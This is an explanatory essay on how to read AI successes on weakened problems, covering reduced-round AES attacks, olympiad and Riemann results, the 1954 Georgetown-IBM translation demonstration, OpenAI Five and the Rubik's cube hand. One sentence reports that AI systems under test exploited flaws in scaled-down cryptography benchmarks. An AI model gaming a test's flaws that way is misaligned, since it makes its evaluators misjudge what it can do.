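# How to read AI results on weakened versions of hard problems

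## What it means to weaken a problem, and what success on it can show

The Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES, is the most widely used cipher of its kind. It scrambles a block of data by repeating a step called a round, and the version with a 128-bit key has ten rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a faster attack that the company's AI model Claude worked out against a seven-round version. Such news reaches the public under headlines like Live Science's *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption systems*, followed by a question about whether the reader's data was in danger. Someone who sees "AI breaks seven-round AES" has to decide whether the result shows that the full cipher is at risk, that the AI is remarkable, or neither.

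In cryptography and many other fields, AI systems often succeed first on a weakened version of a hard problem. A weakened version is the same problem made easier by cutting its size, adding help or assumptions, restricting its rules, or simplifying the test for success. The full problem is the one people care about, at its real size and under its real conditions. A result carries over when the method that worked on the weakened version also makes progress on the full problem. Not all results carry over, and the headline rarely shows whether one does.

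### Ways of weakening a problem

- Fewer rounds: cryptanalysts, the people who study how to break ciphers, attack AES with five, six or seven rounds in place of ten. This is a reduced-round attack.
- Smaller parameters: HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, comes in several sizes, and the cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, calls the smallest, HAWK-256, a toy version.
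- A more generous attacker model: the analyst supposes that an attacker can have any message encrypted under the secret key and see the output, which few real eavesdroppers can do.
- An extra assumption: OpenAI's September 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down lets an outside force act on the fluid. The stronger November result that Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports does without the force.
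- A partial bound in place of a proof: the Riemann hypothesis places all the "nontrivial" zeros of a certain function on one line, and a research version of Claude proved that at least 67.2% of them lie there, up from 41.6%, according to Anthropic.
- Restricted or relaxed rules: Google's AlphaProof took several days over problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), as the research group behind Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) notes, while human contestants get 4.5 hours for three problems.
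- Simpler scoring: many tests of AI mathematics mark only the final answer, whereas IMO graders give at most one point out of seven for a correct answer without a proof.

One result can combine several of these. The seven-round attack drops three rounds and also grants the attacker a huge supply of chosen messages.

The items on the list also differ in whether a success is a result about the original object or a substitute. The 67.2% bound is a true statement about the zeros of the original function. An attack on seven-round AES applies to a different cipher, which nobody uses, and doesn't directly show anything about the ten-round cipher. This difference doesn't settle which method is more likely to carry over to the full problem. A partial bound can come from a technique that stalls far short of 100%, and an attack on a cut-down cipher can turn out to extend to the full one.

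### Powers of two as a measure of cost

Cryptographers express the number of steps in an attack as a power of two. For example, 2^40 is 40 twos multiplied together, or about 1.1 trillion steps. Adding 1 to the exponent doubles the work, and adding 10 multiplies it by about a thousand.

The notation suits the subject because the work of breaking a cipher tends to grow exponentially, which means that adding a fixed amount to the size of the problem multiplies the work. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values. Each extra bit adds almost no work for the key's owner but doubles the work for anyone who tries every key in turn.

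*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gives the approximate number of steps needed for the best earlier attacks on five, six and seven rounds of AES. The right-hand column below shows how long each attack would take on an imaginary machine that does a billion steps a second.

| Rounds of AES | Approximate cost | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2^16 | less than a thousandth of a second |
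| 6 | 2^40 | 18 minutes |
| 7 | 2^100 | 40 trillion years |

The sixth round multiplies the computation required by about 17 million, and the seventh multiplies it by about a billion billion. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of progress toward the full problem, and seven rounds out of ten does not mean 70% of the way. Most other ways of shrinking a problem have the same limitation.

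Large speed-ups can also matter less than they sound. If the seven-round attack were a thousand times faster, it would still take the imaginary machine about 40 billion years. In *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson (2019) complains about colleagues who compare such figures without asking what they mean, and notes that 2^200 operations are just as impossible as 2^256.

### Why researchers bother with them

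Researchers can often make almost no progress on the full problem. After nearly thirty years, the best attacks on full AES-128 that assume a single secret key beat trying every key by about two bits, a factor of four, according to Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, the technical paper on Claude's attack. If researchers had studied only the full ten-round cipher, they would have had very little to publish or compare, but with some rounds removed, they have attacks to find, improve and rank. Anthropic gives the usual two reasons for studying weakened ciphers: a technique might one day extend to the full cipher, and simpler sub-problems help researchers estimate how strong the full cipher is.

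Progress on rounds also gives designers a number to guide their decisions. This is what cryptographers call the security margin, the gap between the number of rounds specified and the number known to be insufficient. If published attacks break more rounds over time, anyone can see the margin shrink long before data is at risk.

Results on weakened versions are also easier to check. If an attack is practical enough to run to the end on real hardware, anybody can test it by choosing a secret key and seeing whether the program recovers it. Code that breaks a small HAWK key can be checked this way. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, thinks checking has become the bottleneck now that models produce so many results that look real but aren't. When a speed-up exists only on paper, experts have to check it themselves or examine the wording of a computer-checked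 proof. Nasr and Carlini could not run their attack, so they tested its parts separately and ran the whole of it on a miniature relative of AES, where trying every key takes only 2^24 steps. The attack takes more work than brute force on that miniature, so the run showed only that the parts fit together.

Shrinking a problem can also mislead, as Fluri and colleagues acknowledge. A scheme's security can collapse suddenly below some size, so that a trivial attack works on the small version but reveals nothing about the large one. Techniques that succeed on a small scheme may not generalize. Shrinking can also create a weakness that the original never had, called a scaling artifact. Fluri and colleagues used a language model to help design many of their smaller variants, and the AI systems under test exploited subtle flaws in some of them.

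### Three hypotheses that one result can bear on

Success on a weakened version may count as evidence that the full problem is closer to being solved, that the system has a certain skill (such as finding new attacks without expert help), or that later systems will go further. People move from one of these claims to another without noticing, which causes much of the disagreement over AI results.

The claims have to be judged separately because each calls for a different comparison. For the cipher, the comparison is between a world in which full AES is broken within ten years and one in which it never is. A modest speed-up at seven rounds is about equally likely in both, because human researchers improved the seven-round attacks several times between 2000 and 2013 while the full cipher remained unbroken.

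A system that can do original cryptanalysis could produce a correct attack better than any in the literature, but one that can only repeat what it has read almost never would. So if the attack is correct and people didn't supply the key idea, the announcement is strong evidence of Claude's skill, though weak evidence about AES. Green reads it this way, calling the AES result a small increment in knowledge of the cipher in the same post that urges anyone who thinks AI progress is slowing to stop thinking so. Fluri and colleagues defend their benchmark on similar grounds, arguing that the scaled-down schemes may hold little interest for cryptography but still test models because they are hard.

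The claim about later systems needs a series of results, because one success can't show how fast systems are improving. Anthropic reports that within a year language models went from failing on the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that human reviewers had missed. Anthropic sells the models, so its report warrants some skepticism, but Green also describes measurable progress over five months on problems that Green chose.

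Better AI systems won't necessarily break AES. Aumasson praises Anthropic's work but is confident that language models won't break any established cryptographic scheme. He argues partly that designers of ciphers like AES try to remove every pattern an attacker could reason about, and that people have already searched hard for any attacks that remain. A reader can accept nearly everything Anthropic reports about Claude's skill and still agree with him about AES.

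### Bayes's rule in odds form

The comparisons above have a standard arithmetic. Bayes's rule, written with odds, is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before the evidence arrives, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, explained the rule to fellow CIA analysts with the case of a foreign army moving troops to a border. Suppose the move is twice as likely if war is imminent as if it isn't, so that the ratio is 2. If an analyst had put the odds of war at 1 to 4, a chance of 20%, the line reads:

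1/4 × 2 = 1/2

The odds of war are now 1 to 2, or a chance of about 33%. The evidence has raised the chance a fair amount, but war is still not likely.

The rule makes the analyst consider how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were *false*, which people tend to overlook when they are excited. In Zlotnick's second example, threats and military alerts have already convinced the analyst that the big power will either invade its neighbor or bully it to the very edge of invasion. Troops then move to the border. The move is dramatic, but it would happen in either case, so the ratio is close to 1 and multiplying by it changes almost nothing.

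Problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) are a weakened version of research mathematics. The mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six IMO problems, enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal revealed little about new abilities. On a difficulty scale kept by the coach of the US team, the hardest of the five solved problems rated 25, and a Google system had already solved a problem rated 30 in an American contest. The sixth problem rated 50, and no system solved it. Models would probably have solved the five easier problems whether or not they had a new ability to do creative mathematics.

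The same medal was some evidence for a different hypothesis, that language models had improved at writing proofs. The models had a single submission for each problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap, which an unreliable prover would be unlikely to manage. Epoch AI had said before the contest that a medal for a language model would show this improvement, and that only a creative solution would show a new kind of ability. Committing to an interpretation in advance guards against deciding afterwards that one had expected the result all along. Epoch AI had also given a 60% chance that a language model would solve three problems, so five was more than it expected, and its verdict of "little learned" rests on how easy those five turned out to be.

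Failures are also evidence. Aumasson suggests that the more significant fact about Claude's work on AES may be that it found no stronger attack. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the search was to find a stronger attack if one existed, and a search of about a week could easily have missed one.

A ratio near 1 leaves the odds about where they were, but it is easily mistaken for one that lowers them. Litt wrote after the olympiad that AI gold medals did not put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly on the horizon. When Claude's 67.2% bound appeared, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. Then, on November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a computer-checked proof, found with Claude. Litt and Scientific American may each have judged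 fairly what one result showed about one problem, but what the run of results showed about the next system was a separate question. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at a dinner the night before the news asked whether an AI proof was still several years off. The computer scientist answered that he was no longer sure of such things, given AI's earlier partial results.

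## Machine translation in 1954: a demonstration with a small vocabulary

On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards and fed them to an IBM 701 computer, which printed English translations within seconds. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), announced that an electronic "brain" had translated Russian for the first time, and the New York Times put the story on its front page. The full problem was to translate any Russian text, especially scientific papers. Seventy years of later work have shown how much of the result carried over to that problem.

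### Sixty sentences and a dictionary to fit them

After a 1952 conference, Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's Institute of Languages and Linguistics, wanted an experiment "limited in scope but significant in terms of broader implications" instead of more theory. He recruited Paul Garvin, a linguist who knew Russian, and IBM supplied the computer and a programmer, Peter Sheridan.

In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins reconstructs the system from the participants' papers. Dostert and Garvin chose short statements about organic chemistry and added some sentences of general interest. IBM reported more than sixty sentences, and Hutchins counts 61. They include "They prepare TNT out of coal" and "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning." The dictionary held only what those sentences needed. It had 250 entries, some whole words and others only stems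 or endings, and none had more than two English equivalents.

The program also had six rules. One copied a word across, and another swapped a pair of words. The other four chose between two English equivalents by checking a neighboring entry for a code number, and one of these four could also change the word order. Before Sheridan programmed the rules, people who knew no Russian tested them by hand with cards.

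Newspapers especially liked the sentence "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius." The table shows, step by step, how the program translated it, using the codes Hutchins gives.

| Russian item | English options | How the program chose | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | only one option | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal / angle | flag on the next item, -a, for the second option | angle |
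| -a | of / blank | no flag on the stem before it, so the first option, moved in front | of angle |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | only one option | is determined |
| otnoshyenyi- | relation / the relation | flag on the ending of the next word | the relation |
| -yem | by / blank | no flag before it, so the first option, moved in front | by the relation |
| dlyin-, -i | length; of / blank | as for -a | of length |
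| dug-, -yi | arc; of / blank | as for -a | of arc |
| k | to / for | flag on the next stem for the first option | to |
| radyius-, -u | radius; to / blank | flag on k, so no second "to" | radius |

Few reporters tried to explain how the program worked, but some described how it selected between "coal" and "angle". Ubell (1954) told readers of the New York Herald Tribune that the root "ugl" could mean either and that the suffix determined which. But Russian has a separate word for each, and the forms meaning "of coal" and "of angle" have different endings. Garvin had created the ambiguity by splitting the words into stem and ending, and the ending was enough to resolve it.

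### What the small vocabulary removed

According to Hutchins, only two verbs in the whole set had two translations because of a real double meaning in Russian. One was *yavlyayetsya*, for which dictionaries offer "appear", "occur", "be" and "represent", among others. Garvin allowed "appears" and "constitutes", and the program chose between them by checking a flag on the word just before the verb. "Vladimir" had the flag for "appears", while "law", "understanding" and "compounds" had the flag for "constitutes". In the sentence with "compounds", the subject of the verb is "science", a few words earlier, so the flagged word had no grammatical bearing on the choice. The ordinary Russian for "Vladimir is the director" uses the same verb. Even with "director" added to the dictionary, the program would have begun its translation with "Vladimir appears".

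The program was given only sentences its designers had foreseen. The set had no questions, negatives or compound sentences, and nearly all its verbs were in the third person. Russian has no words for "the" and "a", which is a problem for every program that translates it into English, so Garvin used few sentences that needed them and coded those few individually. A Russian case ending can correspond to any of several English prepositions, but Garvin assigned each ending a single preposition or none. He later admitted choosing "that which impressionistically seemed the most frequent."

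With a vocabulary this small, a linguist can check every pair of adjacent words that will occur and set the flags accordingly. Two hundred and fifty entries can form 62,500 ordered pairs, and the sixty sentences contained a few hundred of them at most. A dictionary of 20,000 entries can form 400 million, and its compiler can't know which will appear in future chemistry journals. Much of the difficulty of translation is handling combinations that nobody has prepared for, and cutting the vocabulary to fit the sentences removed that difficulty. In later milestones under restricted rules, such as those in the video game Dota 2, the system at least faced opponents whose moves nobody had written down beforehand.

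Hutchins thinks the demonstration was only partly a trick. The chemistry sentences followed a few patterns, such as "They produce X out of Y", and the program could have translated many more sentences with those patterns if its dictionary had contained more nouns. But the general-interest sentences, which the newspapers preferred to quote, depended on codes that Garvin had written for them alone.

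### What people predicted

Dostert was more careful than the headlines. He warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other, according to Kenny (1954) in the Christian Science Monitor. He also called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the Wright brothers' first flights. But in the same statement he forecast that in five years, perhaps three, electronic translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact." IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected a special translating machine within three to five years, with German and French to follow Russian.

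Journalists went further. Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, told Times readers there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. That was a reasonable claim, but storage was not the obstacle. Ubell predicted that the machine would eventually translate a sentence about a woman who taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework, choosing the right sense of "taxi" and "apron" from the context. Hutchins suspects that this forecast was Ubell's own.

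Dostert estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That was 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary but only about 17 times its number of rules, so he was assuming that the language would get more regular as the dictionary grew. The demonstration did not support this assumption. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported that six rules had been enough for all the words in the test, but Garvin had designed the rules and the dictionary codes together for a fixed set of sentences. Nobody had counted how many more rules it would take to translate a new page of Russian.

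At least one expert already held the opposite view. The year before the demonstration, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician whom the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had hired in 1951 to survey the field, wrote that fully automatic, high-accuracy translation "seems out of the question in the near future" (Bar-Hillel, 1953).

### The money, the box and the pen

The demonstration succeeded at raising money. The Central Intelligence Agency, through the National Science Foundation, gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million. Research groups started at MIT and in Britain, Italy and the Soviet Union. By the end of the decade, machine translation had become what Bar-Hillel (1959) called "a multi-million dollar affair".

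The method did much less well. Georgetown's new team of more than twenty researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then dropped it. The small vocabulary was only part of the problem. A Soviet prototype of 1956 had only 952 English words, but its designers recorded whether each word was a noun, a verb or an adjective and kept the grammar separate from the dictionary. Hutchins notes that this let them extend the system to new subjects, which Garvin's flags did not allow.

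Bar-Hillel thought that better grammar would not be enough either. In his example, from *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), a boy named John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages have different words for the two. Any reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. Neither the text nor any dictionary or grammar gives these relative sizes.

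Bar-Hillel was arguing against an idea from the mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research. Weaver suggested that a program could determine a word's meaning from enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they also use what they know. When colleagues proposed giving that knowledge to the machine, he answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that people know an unlimited number of facts because they infer them as needed. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. No one had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

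Bar-Hillel also explained why partial success looked so encouraging. Suppose a twenty-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen words and leaves four with three options each, only 3^4, or 81, renderings remain. The work seems almost done because more than 99% of the possibilities are gone, but the four remaining words are the ones the program's methods can't settle. He called this a case of the "80% fallacy", and estimated that the last 20% would take many times the effort of the first 80%. Counting eliminated renderings misleads in the same way as counting broken rounds of a cipher.

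By 1964 the sponsors also had doubts, and the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) began to review the field at the request of the National Science Foundation's director. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), became the most famous document in the history of machine translation. Its main finding, Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science*, was that no machine had translated general scientific text and none would soon. The committee counted only translations that were usable without human editing. According to a summary by the translation company Pangeanic, it also found human translation cheaper for documents with more than 20 readers. Nelson thought the report might leave the field with "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower," but some American projects survived.

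ALPAC also misread the 1954 result, this time to the field's disadvantage. The committee compared sentences from the original system with output from a later Georgetown program and observed that only the later output needed correction. It concluded that the field had failed to sustain its early progress. But the later program was translating real documents, a much harder task than the one in New York.

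### The first-step fallacy and what came after

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, called the reasoning behind such forecasts the "first-step fallacy", a phrase he credited to Bar-Hillel. People who commit it assume that continuing from an early, limited success will lead to the goal. Dreyfus compared them to someone who climbs a hill and concludes that they will reach the sky if they keep going. An early success doesn't show whether an unseen obstacle lies ahead.

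He was right about the 1954 method, and Bayes's rule shows why. The demonstration would have succeeded whether or not Garvin's coding could have grown to handle general Russian, because the same people had chosen the sentences and written the codes. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1. The demonstration showed that a commercial computer could look up words and apply rules to them, which nobody had demonstrated in public before.

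Dreyfus concluded more broadly that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress toward AI or that AI was even possible. Later progress in translation is evidence against that conclusion. From about 1990, researchers, led by a group at IBM, built statistical systems that learned from large collections of human translations, and around 2016 the big online services switched to neural networks. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) lists the titles of the yearly reports from WMT, the field's main conference, and these show the most recent change. In the 2023 title, large language models were "here but not quite there yet", and in the 2024 title their "era" had arrived. The knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought someone would have to put into an encyclopedia came largely from training on enormous amounts of text.

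Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, had people grade translations of whole documents in a test that the organizers had deliberately made harder. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led in 14 language pairs, while the human translations reached the top group in only six of 15. The best system from English into Russian, the reverse of the 1954 direction, averaged 84.8 out of 100, with 94.8 on fiction but 77.0 on transcribed speech. The best average into Maasai, an East African language, was 11.5.

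The 2026 test was even harder. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026), which uses two AI models as judges, gives GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 about 89 out of 100 on it. Weaker systems still make many errors in ordinary use. In 5,000 real-world samples, 56% of the translations by Tencent's previous model had some inaccuracy. Human editing also still helps. In the automatic ranking of *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), human post-editing, in which a person revises a draft translation, came first with an average rank of 1.3, compared with 13.3 for people who translated from scratch. Human graders might rank them differently. Bar-Hillel had recommended combining machine translation with a human editor in 1960.

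Dostert made two separate errors. He thought the method would scale, which a single page of unseen Russian could have tested in 1954. He also thought the problem would be solved within about five years. Rough but useful translation of general text took around fifty years, and translation that competes with professionals took about seventy. No test of his program could have corrected this forecast, because the date depended on methods, computers and collections of text that didn't yet exist.

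Bar-Hillel avoided the mistake about the method, but his prediction was still wrong. Bar-Hillel (1962) called it "quite certain" that automatic translation, even of scientific material alone, would "never approach" the quality of qualified human translators. He had good evidence that the programs of his day could not reach that quality, and he treated it as evidence about all future programs.

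## Dota 2, the Rubik's cube hand and small-board Go: milestones under easier rules

In 2017, researchers made a mistake like Bar-Hillel's. That August, OpenAI presented a program that beat professionals at a simplified form of Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, wrote that current approaches could not solve the full game and that "we need new ideas". OpenAI's own researchers also expected to need new ideas. In April 2019, a successor trained in much the same way, with about a hundred times as much computation, beat the world champions, though still under easier rules than professionals normally play.

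In Dota 2 each player controls one character, called a hero, with its own abilities. A team wins by destroying a building in the other team's base. Players earn gold and spend it on items. They see only the parts of the map near their own side's units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes. Berner, Brockman and colleagues estimate in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that their program makes about 20,000 decisions in that time, while a game of Go takes about 150 moves.

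### One hero against one hero

The 2017 program played one against one. It learned by self-play, playing copies of itself and shifting toward choices that led to wins and to smaller rewards for things like staying healthy. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists its results from the week of The International, the game's biggest tournament. The program beat the professional Arteezy 10–0 and Sumail, a top one-against-one player, 6–0. On August 11 it beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 on the main stage.

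OpenAI's announcement, *Dota 2* (2017), described the conditions as "standard tournament rules". This was accurate, because some tournaments include one-against-one matches. But PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* pointed out that both sides had to play the same hero, Shadow Fiend, and that the program could play no other kind of match. The restriction removed teammates, the choice of heroes and most of the long-term planning, which are the core difficulties of Dota 2.

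People could beat the program even in the weakened version of the game, although it had defeated professionals and Sumail had called it unbeatable. After the professional matches, OpenAI let people at the tournament try to beat it by any means, and they played more than a thousand games. According to htxt.co.za, all 50 prizes for winning were gone by the end of the night. One trick was to lure the game's computer-controlled soldiers into a chase around the map until the program's tower fell. The professionals had not uncovered these weaknesses because they mostly played the way they would play a person.

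### Putting the rules back

OpenAI Five, the version for team play, began beating amateurs in June 2018 under many restrictions. Both teams played the same five heroes: Necrophos, Sniper, Viper, Crystal Maiden and Lich. Nobody could place wards, which reveal part of the map, or fight Roshan, a powerful monster that teams compete to kill. OpenAI also excluded invisibility, summoned units, illusions, an ability called Scan and six items (Divine Rapier, Bottle, Quelling Blade, Boots of Travel, Tome of Knowledge and Infused Raindrop). Each team had five invulnerable couriers, which carry items to heroes, while the normal game at the time gave each team one courier that could be killed.

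OpenAI (2018) acknowledged that wards and Roshan were central to professional play and that the limit on heroes made the game very different from the one elite teams play. The table shows how the rules changed across the matches that Berner and colleagues list.

| Date | Main restrictions | Results for OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Same five heroes on both sides, no wards, Roshan or invisibility, five couriers | 4–0 against OpenAI staff and audience members |
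| August 5, 2018 | 18 heroes, five couriers, no Bottle or Divine Rapier | 2–1 against commentators and former professionals |
| August 9, 2018 | As on August 5 | 1–2 against Team Secret |
| August 22–23, 2018 | One courier, third party chose the heroes | 0–1 against paiN Gaming, 0–1 against Chinese star players |
| October 2018 | One courier, limited heroes | 3–0 against Team Lithium |
| January–February 2019 | Bottle and Divine Rapier now allowed | 4–0 against SG Esports, 3–0 against Alliance |
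| April 13, 2019 | 17 heroes, no items that control several units | 2–0 against OG, the world champions |

Several of the Dota 2 restrictions turned out to be minor. In July 2018, OpenAI announced that it had restored wards and Roshan after about a month of work, and noted that many commenters had expected this to take another year.

The couriers looked more important because they kept bringing healing items, which let the program's heroes attack without going home to recover. Many observers felt that they were not watching real Dota. OpenAI switched from five couriers to one less than a week before The International and lost both games there. In *The International 2018* (2018), OpenAI did not blame the new rule. Other results support the company on this point, because the program had already lost twice to Team Secret with five couriers, and by October it was beating professionals with one.

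OpenAI (2019) attributed its Dota 2 system's improvement between The International and the match with OG mainly to eight times as much training computation. The later version won 99.9% of games against the earlier one, although it had the advantage of training on the current edition of the game.

### Seventeen heroes out of 117

Two restrictions remained in the match with OG. Both teams had to choose from the 17 heroes, out of the game's 117, that OpenAI Five supported (the August pool without Lich, whom an update had changed). The match also excluded the items Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style and Necronomicon and the Illusion Rune power-up, all of which let a player control several units at once.

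The program also had help from hand-written scripts, which controlled the courier and decided the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities. The game supplied its state as lists of numbers, so the program never had to read the screen or click around the map to check on an enemy. OpenAI had slowed the program's reaction time from 80 milliseconds to an average of 217, close to the 250 typical of people.

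The limit on heroes mattered most. Before a match, teams take turns picking heroes, and professionals consider this draft one of the hardest parts of the game. OpenAI (2018) reported that when the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for OpenAI Five on August 5, the program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before play began, and it lost. With 17 heroes, there are 4,900,896 ways to fill two teams of five, few enough for OpenAI to predict the result of each and search for the best pick. With 117 heroes, there are about 22 quadrillion, or 4.6 billion times as many, so OpenAI would have needed a different way to draft.

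It is less clear whether the training would have worked with every hero. Berner and colleagues compared early training runs and found that learning with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. They suggested that a full run might reach similar skill with about 20% more training. But that experiment was itself a weakened version, because it covered only the early part of training and the test games used just five heroes. OpenAI also tried adding heroes directly, training for several weeks with up to 25, but the system's play with the new heroes reached only roughly the 95th percentile of players, well short of professional level. The company believed that the problem was solvable, but it retired OpenAI Five from competition before solving it.

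The win over OG is therefore strong evidence that long team games don't need a new kind of algorithm, contrary to what Irpan and OpenAI had expected. If they did, more training with the old kind would probably not have beaten the world champions, even with only 17 heroes. But the win is weak evidence that the program could master the other hundred heroes, because a program that could never do so might have beaten OG just as easily.

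OpenAI also repeated its open challenge, letting anyone play OpenAI Five online from April 18 to 21, 2019. The program won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%), and 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it. In 3,140 of those wins the human side abandoned the game, sometimes right after the draft. Without them, the program still won 4,075 of 4,117 games (99.0%). The challenge was a much better test than the two games against OG, and OpenAI Five held up far better than the 2017 program had, but it was still playing the 17-hero version of the game.

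Later systems have dropped some of the help that OpenAI Five had. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, plays from the screen image with a virtual keyboard and mouse, and can follow instructions in games it wasn't trained on. It still has trouble with very long tasks. In May 2025 Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, a role-playing game, but with software that extracted map information from the game's memory. These systems are more general than OpenAI Five, but neither faced world champions, which is what made the OG match hard.

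### The robot hand and the word "solve"

In October 2019 OpenAI announced that two neural networks had learned to "solve the Rubik's Cube" using a five-fingered robot hand. The dispute that followed was mostly about which parts of the job the networks had done. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) describes the following division of labor.

| Part of the task | How the system did it |
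|---|---|
| Choosing which faces to turn | Kociemba's algorithm, a conventional solver |
| Finding the cube's position and orientation | A neural network reading three cameras |
| Measuring how far each face had turned | Sensors inside the cube in the best runs, the camera network in others |
| Locating the fingertips | A motion-capture system |
| Moving the fingers | A second neural network, trained in simulation |

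The researchers gave each version of the system ten attempts at a sequence of 26 quarter turns, the most that any scrambled cube can require. For convenience, the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which takes the same movements. With the sensor cube, the best version finished the sequence twice, which is the 20% success rate that OpenAI reported for the hardest scrambles. The 60% rate for easier scrambles comes from the same ten attempts, six of which got at least halfway, equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 turns. With cameras alone, two attempts got halfway and none finished.

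With only ten attempts, two successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The hardest scrambles are also extremely rare, so the hand would have solved a typical scramble more than 20% of the time.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, called OpenAI's announcement misleading. Wiltz (2019), in *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*, reports the objections that the hand followed a solver's instructions and had not worked out the solution itself, that the cube contained sensors, that the success rate was low, and that OpenAI had not shown the same skill with other objects. Marcus found the work impressive but would have preferred a title like "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning". In *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, published in The Gradient, he added that the solver dated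 from 1992 and that the Washington Post had to publish a correction saying the research was about handling the cube, not solving the puzzle.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, replied that he was "surprised and saddened by all the bad faith criticism", according to The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed*. Wojciech Zaremba, who led the robotics team, said that OpenAI also had weaker results without sensors, and that the vision system was the limiting factor. When Marcus wrote that the success rate without sensors was zero for fully scrambled cubes, Zaremba replied, "Not true Gary." The published figures support Marcus on the hardest scramble, where the camera-only version failed all ten times, but not on easier ones.

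OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) disclosed in the main text that the solver was Kociemba's algorithm, and a footnote explained that the team was concentrating on perception and dexterity, which were still difficult for machines. But Marcus was right about the wording, because a reader who stopped at the headline would naturally have thought that the networks had learned the puzzle.

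The solver mattered little for judging progress in robotics, though. Ordinary software had been able to find the moves for decades, and Wiltz mentions a purpose-built machine from 2018 that solved a cube in 0.38 seconds. A learned solver would have made the headline accurate without making the hand any more capable. The sensors mattered more as a simplification, because a general-purpose robot has to handle objects without built-in sensors. Removing them cut the average number of successful movements from 26.8 to 12.8.

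Using a simulated hand removed the core difficulty, but OpenAI had already lifted that restriction by moving to a real one. According to Irpan (2019), the team started in May 2017 and solved the cube in simulation by July. It needed another year to get a real hand to turn a solid block, and 14 months more to get it to handle the cube. Friction, elasticity and wear are hard to measure and harder to simulate, so a policy (the network that picks the movements) can learn movements that work only in the simulator.

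Akkaya and colleagues measured this with the block, counting how many times in a row the hand could turn it as instructed, up to 50. Two policies looked nearly equal in simulation, where they averaged 42.5 and 46.7, but on the real hand the first averaged 2.7 and the second 32.0.

Much of the difference came from automatic domain randomization. Training began in one simulated environment. Whenever the policy did well enough, the program widened the range of cube sizes, weights, friction and other properties, so the policy had to adapt to conditions it could not memorize. The second policy also trained longer and at a larger scale. Liang and Kurenkov, in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, considered the rest of the approach largely identical to the previous year's work on the block.

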